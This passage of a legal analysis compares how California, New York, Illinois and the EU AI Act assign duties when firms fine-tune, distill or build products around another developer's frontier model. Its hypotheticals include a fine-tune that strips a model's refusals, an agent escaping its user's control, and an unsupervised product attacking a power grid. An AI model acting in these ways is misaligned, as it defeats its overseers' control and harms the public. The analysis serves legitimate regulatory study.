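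A disaster on this scale probably counts as a critical safety incident for Firm A. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by what a developer does, including its "deployment" of a model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, as Firm A did when it released the weights that B1 changed. If that release materially contributed to the deaths, the harm came from a risk Firm A created. The contribution would be hard to deny, because Firm A's model supplied nearly all of the ability.

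Firm A might reply that another company's model would have given the same instructions. That would not help its case, because SB 53 excludes information only if it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a chemistry textbook.

The duty to report is less clear for smaller harms. Suppose an agent running on B1's version escapes its user's control and kills one person. A loss of control that kills someone is reportable, but that part of the definition does not mention the developer's deployment. Firm A's duty therefore depends on whether B1's version counts as one of "its" models. It may not, because B1 trained and runs it, and SB 1047 shows that California legislators knew how to include derivatives explicitly. But "pertaining to" is a loose phrase, and B1's version is Firm A's model with half a percent more training.

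The most direct official evidence comes from New York, whose reporting duty uses the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Governor Kathy Hochul's memo approving the law. The memo allows a developer reporting on a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" to describe the limits of its knowledge. Hochul evidently expected original developers to report on other people's versions at least sometimes. But that sentence is not in the final statute, and the memo refers to "an incident report, if any", so it is weak evidence even in New York.

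Firm A also has to report the incident only if it knows about it. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and SB 53 does not require Firm A to monitor copies of its model on other people's computers. If B1 is not a frontier developer, it has no duty to tell the state either, although any member of the public may file a report.

Amendments in 2025 made it less likely that the state would learn about altered copies. The July draft required a report of any unauthorised access to a model's weights, or modification of them. The enacted text requires one only if death or bodily injury results, so a thief could copy and fine-tune Firm A's weights without triggering a report until somebody was hurt. The July draft also counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If one gang used B1's version in 12 attacks that killed ten people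 each, the 120 deaths would have exceeded that draft's threshold of 100. Under the enacted text, each attack would count separately, and none would meet the threshold of more than 50.

### When a changed version needs a new transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". SB 53 does not define "substantially", but a large developer must explain in its framework how it determines when a change is big enough, so each company sets its own threshold. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company ignores its threshold. It is less clear whether he could challenge a threshold that was too high, although he might argue that a particular change was substantial whatever the framework said. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework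 and have only the statute's wording to guide them.

The act also does not specify which version to measure a change from. If a company compares each update with the one before, a long series of small updates could produce a very different model without requiring a new report.

The firm that deploys the changed version is responsible for the report, so Firm A does not have to publish one about B1's model, and B1 does only if it is a frontier developer. The phrase "an existing frontier model" covers other developers' models as well as the deployer's own. A rival laboratory that was already a frontier developer because of its own models would therefore have to publish a report if it substantially modified Firm A's model and released the result. If only a firm's own compute counts, the same $1 million change would require a report from the rival but not from B1.

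### New York's first version and what replaced it

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The two versions treat modified models very differently.

The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act did not count the compute used for fine-tuning in its definition of a frontier model. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as some distilled models. It barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had a rule on harm inflicted by someone other than the developer,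 which the final text lacks.

According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, harm by an "intervening human actor" counts as resulting from the developer's activities only if three conditions hold. The developer's activities must have been a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct must have been reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, better security or a safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's summary reverses the last condition, describing harm that could *not* have been reasonably prevented.

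An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate was stricter on developers, counting the harm if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the other person to inflict it. Firm A would meet that test in the case of the chemical weapon, since B1 could not have built such a model for $1 million. The outcome under the three conditions would be less clear. Firm A's release was surely a substantial factor, and original developers can foresee that people will strip refusals from open weights. It is harder to say whether a chemical attack is a *probable* consequence. Firm A could also have prevented B1's change by keeping the weights private, but a court would have had to decide whether that was a reasonable alternative design or amounted to a ban on open-weight models.

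The final text, from the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with one close to California's. It sums compute and defines a frontier developer as SB 53 does, so B1's status is just as uncertain in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the model definition now follows California's and has no cost threshold.

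RAISE no longer contains the three-part test. It instead preserves a large developer's freedom to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. This clause lets Firm A blame B1 but gives a court no rule for deciding whether Firm A is right. It matters little when RAISE itself is enforced, because the act's penalties, like SB 53's, punish breaches of its duties rather than the harm. The act also creates no right for victims to sue.

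The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a journalist showed Firm A good evidence that B1's version had helped to kill 60 people, the 72 hours would start even if Firm A was not yet certain. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

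New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. If a court counted the compute used to train the original model toward a fine-tuner's total, this exemption would keep some students from being classed as frontier developers, but it would not protect hobbyists or start-ups. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Distillation

The 2025 version of RAISE was unusual in making distillation a legal category. It defined "knowledge distillation" as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Supervised learning means training on examples paired with the desired answers. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute used to train it cost more than $5 million.

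Suppose Firm D questions Firm A's model many times and trains a smaller one on the answers, using 6×10^24 FLOP at a cost of $6 million. Firm D's model would have counted as a frontier model if it roughly matched Firm A's. Firm D would still not have had the duties of a "large developer", because that term covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The rule would mostly have applied to leading laboratories that distilled their own models or each other's. It would not have made Firm A answerable for Firm D's work merely because Firm A's model supplied the answers.

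The definition was also easy to get around. It did not cover a distilled model as large as the original, which was not "smaller", or a noticeably weaker one, which did not have similar capabilities. Someone could also have argued that reinforcement learning guided by the larger model's scores was not supervised learning.

The final RAISE Act and SB 53 do not mention distillation. Firm D has not modified Firm A's model, so Firm A's compute is not counted, and Firm D's model is at 6 percent of the threshold. The result would be the same if Firm A had distilled the smaller model itself. The public would get no transparency report on it, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

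SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover smaller models because they define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, with no compute threshold. They protect only employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. If one of those employees at Firm A had reasonable cause to believe that its distilled model posed a catastrophic risk, they could warn the Attorney General and sue if the company retaliated. Firm D's staff would have no such protection unless Firm D qualified as a frontier developer through another model.

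### Illinois

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same compute sum, and its definitions have no separate category for distilled models and no rule on intervening human actors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions "materially identical" to those in California and New York.

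Illinois, though, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. This wording may matter for a company like B1 because it omits California's phrase "the person has used," the best textual reason for ignoring Firm A's compute. B1 trained a frontier model, and the model's total compute, including Firm A's run, meets the specification. B1 could still argue that "using" describes what the trainer did, but its case is weaker than in California. The same fine-tune could therefore make B1 a frontier developer only in Illinois.

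| | California SB 53 | New York, signed December 2025 | New York, as amended March 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a frontier model | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Adds fine-tuning to the original run | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate rule for distilled models | No | Yes, above $5 million | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

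Being a large developer in Illinois would be expensive for B1's hospital group. From 2027 it would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, and from 2028 it would need a published framework and an annual independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. The audits might also help clarify "substantially modified", a vague term that Illinois copied from California. Auditors must report material departures from the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, so someone outside the company will check whether a new version should have had a report.

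### Who could settle the definitions

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack is unlikely to clarify who counts as a frontier developer, because it rests on other laws and no other company had modified OpenAI's models.

Congress could replace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as the states do, including the phrase "materially contribute", and adds help with cyber weapons to the list of dangers. If Congress adopted that wording, federal law would also leave open how much an original developer's release contributed to a disaster caused by someone who modified the model. The Trump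 administration has also used funding to put pressure on states. Goodwin reports that its July 2025 AI Action Plan told agencies to limit AI-related funding to states whose regulations might make that funding less effective.

New York may be able to act sooner. RAISE creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules implementing the act (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could issue a rule on whether the original developer's compute counts toward a fine-tuner's total, as long as the rule stayed within the statute's text.

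California has given its own agencies less power. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. The enacted text instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether people can tell before training that a definition will cover them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. A rule based on a firm's own compute is better on the first two criteria, because B1 knows how much compute it plans to use but may not know how much Firm A used. Verification is difficult under either rule, since SB 53 does not require anyone to publish compute figures. The recommendations go to the Legislature, which would have to pass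 a new law to adopt them.

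## When does changing a model make someone else its provider under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act puts a developer's duties on a model's "provider" but, like SB 53, does not settle whether someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes one. The European Commission, which alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, has published a numerical test for this. Under that test, none of the B firms becomes a provider if they know or can estimate how much compute Firm A used. Otherwise, B2 and B3 become providers.

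### The gap in the Act

A provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, state that models may be modified or fine-tuned "into new models" (Recital 97). They limit a modifier's duties to the modification, which it might document by adding details of its new training data to the existing paperwork (Recital 109). Neither the recitals nor the articles specify how large a change must be before the modifier becomes a provider.

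An AI system consists of a model plus other components, such as a user interface. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds no equivalent article for models. It instead combines recital 97 with the definition of a provider, and concludes only that placing a modified model on the market "may" make someone its provider.

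The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap with a separate test for models, "significant change". The two tests can give different answers. For example, a hospital could substantially modify a diagnostic system without changing the weights of the model inside it.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. They cover only the AI Act, not EU liability law, so they do not determine who must compensate a victim.

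### Who made the change

The Commission treats changes by the original provider differently from changes by others. It considers a model's "lifecycle" to begin with the large pre-training run, and counts any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. If Firm A used another 10^26 FLOP for retraining, it would still have one model, and would have to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date. If Firm A hired B3 as a contractor to improve the model's Norwegian, the improved model would also be Firm A's.

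When a customer fine-tunes a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection to the developer's servers, it can be unclear who made the change. B3 would upload its Norwegian text, Firm A's machines would adjust the weights, and B3 would use the resulting model without receiving a copy. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. If it were the deciding factor, Firm A would have made the change, and the result would stay within the lifecycle of Firm A's own model, however much compute the fine-tuning used.

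There is a good reason to look at control, even though B3 could reply that the Commission promises only a case-by-case assessment, or Firm A could argue that B3 chose the data and ordered the work. A company that holds the weights can inspect the training data, monitor how customers use the modified model, and withdraw it.

### One third of the original compute

The European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is, roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This presumption covers Firm A's model, which used 2×10^26 FLOP, 20 times the threshold.

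The guidelines' "indicative criterion" for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Firm A's model, the threshold is 6.7×10^25 FLOP, or about $67 million at the assumed price. B3 used 4×10^25 FLOP, so even the largest of the three fine-tuning runs falls short.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same amount of training data requires more compute on a larger model. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, from April 2025, gives a common approximation for large language models:

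compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights in use) × (number of training tokens)

Suppose Firm A trained a model with a trillion weights on 33 trillion tokens, using about 2×10^26 FLOP. Someone who fine-tunes the whole model trains the same number of weights, so that number cancels out when we compare the two runs. Under this approximation, a modifier meets the criterion only by training on more than 11 trillion tokens, a third of Firm A's total. Very few modifiers will do that. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

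The EU threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, so unlike SB 1047's fixed threshold, it grows with the original model. This has an awkward result for the largest models. A company that trains a model from scratch with 1.5×10^25 FLOP has the full systemic-risk duties in the EU, while B3, which uses more than twice as much compute to modify a far more powerful model, has none of them. The Commission could reply that Firm A has already assessed the underlying model's risks, whereas nobody has assessed the other company's model before. The strength of that reply depends on how well Firm A assessed what modifiers like B3 might do.

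Providers are allowed an error of up to 30 percent when they estimate training compute. If Firm A's true figure were 30 percent below its estimate, a third of it would be about 4.7×10^25 FLOP, still slightly more than B3's run used.

### How secrecy moves the line

The one-third test has the same weakness as the percentage threshold in SB 1047's June draft, because the modifier may not know the original model's compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use the relevant legal threshold in its place. The cutoff is then a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22, for any other general-purpose model.

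B1's 10^24 FLOP is below the fallback threshold for Firm A's model. B2's 2×10^25 is six times the threshold and B3's 4×10^25 is twelve times it, so B2 and B3 become providers even though nothing about their models has changed.

The line falls by a factor of 20 because Firm A used 20 times the 10^25 FLOP that the fallback assumes. If Firm A had used 10^27 FLOP, secrecy would have lowered the line by a factor of 100. Secrecy can also raise the line, because the Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk even if it used less than 10^25 FLOP. For a designated model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP, the true line would be 10^24 FLOP, and the fallback would be more than three times higher.

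Firm A can comply with the Act without telling B2 how much compute it used to train its model. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, information about computational resources goes into the technical documentation for the authorities. The separate documentation for firms that build on the model covers its intended tasks, technical requirements, inputs and outputs, and training data. Firm A must also notify the Commission that its model has crossed 10^25 FLOP and report its estimate to two significant figures, but it does not have to tell B2.

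B2 might be able to estimate Firm A's compute itself. If it has downloaded the weights, it can count them, which gives it one of the two numbers in the formula. It still needs the number of training tokens, which a general description of the training data may not reveal. If a researcher had published a credible estimate of Firm A's compute, the Commission might decide that B2 could have used it. The guidelines do not explain how hard a modifier has to try to find or estimate the figure.

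Firm A gains little by staying silent, because it remains the provider of its original model either way. A paying customer facing a provider's duties would presumably ask for the figure, and Firm A would have a commercial reason to supply it. It has less reason to answer someone who downloaded the weights for free.

### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has limited duties. It must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Releasing the modified version under a free and open-source licence can exempt the modifier from the documentation and representative requirements, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. The rules can also apply to a model kept in-house,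 because the Commission counts some internal uses, including those that affect people's rights, as placing a model on the market.

The provider's duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The changed model is then presumed to have systemic risk too, so under the fallback B2 and B3 would each have to notify the Commission within two weeks. They would also have to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. An open-source licence does not exempt them.

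For systemic-risk models, these duties seem to cover the whole changed model, although Recital 109 might seem to limit them to the modification as well. In its consultation, the AI Office rejected that narrower reading and expected the modifier to assess the changed model afresh, using any available information about the original. The final guidelines omit this explanation but still apply the systemic-risk duties to the modifier. It is hard to see how a modifier could meet them by assessing only the modification, since nobody can sensibly test whether B3's Norwegian training data would help to build a weapon without testing the whole model.

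With its notification, B3 may present evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones and so should be left out of the class, but B3 bears the burden of proof. This argument becomes easier as Firm A's model ages, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. B3 cannot rely on good safeguards, because the Commission does not accept them as grounds for taking a model out of the class.

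A firm that modifies a model could be subject to enforcement before the model's original developer. Older models have until August 2027 to comply, and this extension covers a model's whole lifecycle. If Firm A's model qualified, a firm that turned it into a new model in 2026 would probably still have to comply at once.

### Changes that use little compute

Some changes use almost no compute, such as averaging the weights of two models, editing weights directly, or running a model without its filters. These will never reach the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute, so the Commission would have to rely on the underlying test of significant change.

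Under these rules, a merged model can have no responsible provider. Suppose two companies each train a model with 6×10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold, and someone else merges them. The merged model's training compute under the guidelines is the sum of the two, 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. The two companies had no systemic-risk duties for their own models, and the person who merged them used almost no compute. Unless the Commission decides that the merger was a significant change, nobody has to assess the merged model.

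Fine-tuning can cause the same problem. If one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and another adds 2×10^24, the total of 1.1×10^25 exceeds the threshold. But the second company added 22 percent of the original compute, so it does not meet the one-third criterion. If it did not know the first company's figure, the fallback line of 3.3×10^22 would apply and it would become a provider. Learning that figure would therefore help the second company avoid the duties that come with crossing the threshold, even though the figure shows that the model has crossed it.

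The guidelines also do not address a series of small changes. If B2 did four runs of 2×10^25 FLOP each, it would use 8×10^25 FLOP in total, more than a third of Firm A's compute, although no single run would come close to a third. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, advises modifiers to keep a running total, because the Commission and recital 111 emphasise cumulative compute. The advice seems sensible for one company, but it does not help if four unrelated companies fine-tune the model in turn, each starting from the previous company's version.

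Distillation is simpler. Firm D, which trained its model on answers from Firm A's model, would be the provider of its own general-purpose model. The guidelines exclude the compute Firm A used to train its model, but Firm D must count the compute used to generate the answers, unless the answers are publicly accessible. Even if Firm D's total compute stayed under 10^25, its model would have systemic risk if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, because the compute threshold only creates a presumption. California's thresholds have no capability-based alternative.

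### Whether removing refusals is a significant change

B1's run removed every refusal from Firm A's model, but it used too little compute to meet the criterion, even when Firm A's compute is secret. B1 could still become a provider, depending on how much weight the criterion is given.

The European Commission's answers to common questions suggest that a compute threshold decides whether a modifier becomes a provider. They state that this happens "only in exceptional circumstances", when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's guidelines, however, call that figure indicative, require an assessment of each case, and list a change in systemic risk as enough by itself to make the modifier a provider.

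The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted to help providers comply, offers some support for treating B1 as a provider. Its chapter on safety and security says a company should review its risk framework if its systemic risks have changed materially, such as when safeguards become "materially less effective". If weaker safeguards can materially change the systemic risk of Firm A's own model, removing them should be able to do the same in B1's version.

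However, the AI Office assumed in its consultation that, as of April 2025, "no downstream modification significantly changes systemic risk". People could already strip refusals from open-weight models by then, so either the AI Office did not consider that a significant change or it did not have such cases in mind. The Commission also refuses to take safeguards into account when classifying a model, which suggests that it sees systemic risk mainly as a matter of what the model can do, and B1 did not give the model new abilities.

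If the Commission treated B1 as a provider, Firm A would still be the provider of the original model. The consultation gives an example of this, in which one company is responsible for the original model and another for the modified one. So either Firm A is the only provider or both firms are providers.

### What Firm A has to foresee

The Commission imposes systemic-risk duties on modifiers who cross the one-third threshold because it considers that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that Firm A can foresee at least some smaller modifications and should include them in its own risk assessment. The definition of systemic risk supports this reading, because it covers "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects that can spread across the value chain, the succession of firms that build on a model.

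Compute is an imperfect guide to what a developer can foresee. Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes little compute, but it is the most predictable modification. Using far more compute to improve the model's Norwegian is less predictable and much less worrying. A small modification could also be hard to foresee, for instance if a laboratory fine-tuned the model on unpublished data about pathogens. Firm A could not have tested for that, and the laboratory would fall below the compute threshold for becoming a provider, so the Commission's reasoning does not satisfactorily settle who should have assessed the risk.

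The reasoning works fairly well for B1, though. Firm A must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout its model's lifecycle, and it cannot credibly claim that it did not expect the removal of refusals. If Firm A released the weights without considering this, the Commission could pursue it for inadequate risk assessment even if no one was hurt.

The Code of Practice makes some of this more concrete. Its signatories accept that their assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software into which people may integrate the model and the computing resources available when it runs. They also recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and downstream modifiers, which may involve agreements to share information about risks. They commit to a full risk assessment before release, lighter tests at set points afterwards, and monitoring once the model is on the market.

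Firm A would also have to review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it had reason to think the framework was inadequate. Serious incidents involving "similar models" can be such a reason, so Firm A might have to reconsider its own release if criminals used a stripped version of a competitor's open-weight model in an attack. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, and a provider that doesn't sign it must show by other means that it meets its obligations.

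Williams and colleagues set out a more direct rule that lawmakers could adopt. Original developers would have to show that they had evaluated their models for modifications that could increase risk, and take measures against those modifications. Under this rule, Firm A would have to fine-tune its own model to remove the refusals and test what the resulting model could do. Williams and colleagues note that the Act already requires some steps to limit downstream harm, such as sharing information about the model with firms that build on it.

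Providers of systemic-risk models must also track and report serious incidents, which the AI Office defines to include any incident or malfunction of a model that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, such as a death. Suppose again that someone uses B1's version to make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people. If B1 is not the provider of a new model, the natural conclusion is that the incident involves Firm A's model and that Firm A must report it once it finds out. Firm A could object that the model's lifecycle, as the guidelines describe it, covers only Firm A's own changes. But the words "directly or indirectly" make this a weaker defence than the equivalent argument under SB 53. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

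### Paperwork below the line

Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must document a modification that is too small to create a new provider. It interprets this to mean that the duty stays with the original provider, and warns that if nobody updates the documentation, the Act's transparency rules will fail to cover models whose biases and risks have changed.

How the guidelines describe a model's lifecycle makes Orrick's reading doubtful. Firm A must keep its documentation current throughout its model's lifecycle, which includes development by Firm A or on its behalf, but "different considerations" apply to other people's changes. B1's changes are not Firm A's development, so it seems more likely that nobody has to document them. This fits the Commission's stated aim of letting most developers build on existing models without much regulation.

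Giving a modified model a new name is probably not enough to make the modifier its provider, because under the guidelines a modifier becomes the provider only if there is a significant change. Orrick also suggests, however, that a modifier becomes the provider if it puts the changed model on the market under its own name, a rule it takes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law. A broad reading of that rule would make the one-third criterion almost irrelevant, since many firms rename a model after fine-tuning it.

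Modifiers have no duty to inform the original provider, so Orrick recommends contracts that require them to report changes, allow audits, and reimburse any resulting fines. For an ordinary open-source model, such terms could make the original provider lose its exemption from the documentation rules, because the exemption depends on people being free to use and modify the model. The guidelines permit proportionate safety restrictions, but it is unclear how far these can go. This does not affect Firm A, because a model with systemic risk cannot have the exemption. However, Firm A would have difficulty enforcing a contract against anonymous people who downloaded the weights.

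### What the AI Office first proposed

The consultation, which ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025, proposed a stricter rule that presumed a modifier was a provider once it used more than a fixed amount of compute. For the ordinary duties, the threshold was about 3×10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 FLOP that the AI Office then proposed as the threshold for a general-purpose model. For the systemic-risk duties, it was about 3×10^24 FLOP.

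| Firm | April 2025 proposal | Final guidelines, Firm A's compute known or estimable | Final guidelines, Firm A's compute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (10^24 FLOP) | Provider, with paperwork for its changes only | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| B2 (2×10^25 FLOP) | Provider, with systemic-risk duties | Not a provider | Provider, with systemic-risk duties |
| B3 (4×10^25 FLOP) | Provider, with systemic-risk duties | Not a provider | Provider, with systemic-risk duties |

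*Status of each firm that fine-tunes Firm A's model, using the compute criterion alone. Firm C, which did no training, does not meet it in any column.*

The final guidelines keep the old limit for systemic-risk models as a fallback. For other models, the fallback is ten times the old limit, because the Commission raised the threshold for a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The Commission explained that the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits doing research, and were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

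The final guidelines dropped two other parts of the proposal. One would have applied the systemic-risk duties to anyone whose modification of an ordinary model brought the combined compute of the original model and the modification above 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office had included it because nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, and without it the 22 percent fine-tune described above can escape assessment. The other would have treated a provider's own large modifications as distinct models, each with its own documentation. The final guidelines treat them as part of the same model's lifecycle, so Firm A can update its existing documentation.

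The Commission says the consultation, the member states and a pool of experts informed the final text. It justifies the switch to a relative threshold as equal treatment for models of different sizes. That explains why the threshold should rise with the number of weights, but not why a modifier's safety duties should depend on whether the original developer has disclosed the model's training compute.

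### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and the market change. Its page dates them to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10^23 threshold, so the later dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new version.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their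 training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The Commission has not named the recipients. If any of them only fine-tuned someone else's model, its obvious defence would be that it stayed below the one-third threshold, and the AI Office would have to decide whether such a company could still be a provider.

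## When does harm count if the model was one part of a larger piece of software?

Firm C connects Firm A's unmodified weights to tools that open files, run code and send messages. It trains nothing, so no compute threshold can make it the developer or provider of a model. If the product does damage, the cause might be the model, the tools, or the way Firm C combined them. California's legislators wrote an exclusion for this situation into SB 1047 and a shorter one into SB 53. The EU has no such exclusion. Its AI Act treats the model and the system around it separately, each with its own provider.

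### The two Californian exclusions

Both exclusions depend on what the model contributed, but they measure the contribution against different things.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| What the exclusion covers | Harm by a covered model combined with other software, "including other models" | Harm by a frontier model in combination with other software |
| When the harm drops out | The model did not materially contribute to the other software's *ability* to cause or enable the harm | The model did not materially contribute to the *harm* |
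| What the harm then is not | A "critical harm" | Part of a "catastrophic risk" |

SB 1047 needed its exclusion because the bill treated a copy of a model combined with other software as a derivative of that model, and harm caused by a derivative counted against the original developer. Suppose a criminal has a program that can shut down an electricity grid, and adds Firm A's model to translate the program's menus. The combined program would have been a derivative of Firm A's model, so a blackout it caused would have been harm caused by a derivative. Without the exclusion, Firm A would have had to rely on the bill's more general rule about harms that the developer's own conduct did not enable.

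SB 1047's neighbouring exclusions mention both a covered model and a covered model derivative, but this one mentions only a covered model. Read literally, it would not have helped Firm A if the criminal had used B2's fine-tuned version to translate the menus. A court would probably have read it to include derivatives anyway. Any copy combined with software was already a derivative, so the exclusion would otherwise have covered nothing.

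### Three versions of one blackout

Suppose Firm C's product, with no human supervising it, shuts down an electricity grid and causes $1.2 billion of damage in a single incident. That exceeds the thresholds in both SB 1047 ($500 million) and SB 53 ($1 billion), so whether the harm counts against Firm A depends on what its model did.

| Role of Firm A's model | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned the attack, which ordinary tools carried out | Counts, unless a court reads "ability" narrowly | Counts |
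| Formatted text for a program that could already do the damage | Excluded | Excluded |
| Did one essential part, while another developer's model did the rest | Counts for both models | Counts for both models |
| Did one part that the other developer's model could also have done | Arguably excluded for both models | Counts for both models |

*Whether the harm still counts after each exclusion.*

In the version where the model plans, the tools are a network scanner and a remote-control program that engineers have used for years. Both tools do whatever their user commands, and Firm A's model works out which commands will bring down the grid and in what order. This is an easy case under SB 53 because the plan plainly contributed to the blackout.

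Firm A could argue from SB 1047's wording that the exclusion would have applied even though the model ran the attack. The remote-control program could always send those commands, so the model arguably gave the *other software* no ability it lacked. On that reading, the tools extended the model's abilities.

A court would have had good reasons to reject the argument. SB 1047 counted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" them, and when a model only gives instructions, someone or something else must carry them out. Nearly every cyberattack uses ordinary software at some point, so the narrow reading would have left almost nothing for that part of the definition to cover. The relevant ability was also the ability to cause *the* harm, meaning this blackout, and the tools could not have caused it without direction. SB 53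 reaches the same result more directly.

In the formatting version, a criminal has a program that can bring down the grid by itself and uses Firm C's product to turn its activity log into a tidy report. The model contributed to neither the program's ability nor the harm, so both exclusions apply.

The case is harder if the program needs its list of targets in a particular layout and the model rearranges the list. The attack would not have happened that night without this step, although a short script or an hour of typing could have replaced it. Under SB 1047, Firm A could argue that the program's ability was already complete. Under SB 53, it would have to concede that its model played a part in the harm and argue that the part was not material. It should win both arguments, but the second depends entirely on the word "material", which neither statute defines.

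The two tests differ more when the model makes a mistake. For example, a program might control the valves of a chemical plant, using Firm A's model to convert the operators' notes into settings. Suppose the model turns "5.0" into "50", the valve opens too far, and 60 people die. The program could always open the valve that far, so SB 1047's exclusion would arguably have applied. SB 53's exclusion would not, because the model's error led directly to the deaths. Even so, this would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which also requires the model to have given expert-level help with a weapon, committed an unsupervised cyberattack or one of four crimes, or evaded control. An accidental conversion error is none of these.

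The change of wording matters most when a product uses models from two developers. Suppose Firm C's product sends planning to Firm A's model and code-writing to a model from Firm E, another frontier developer. Under SB 1047, the phrase "including other models" made each model "other software" relative to the other. SB 53 omits the phrase, though a running model is software in any ordinary sense.

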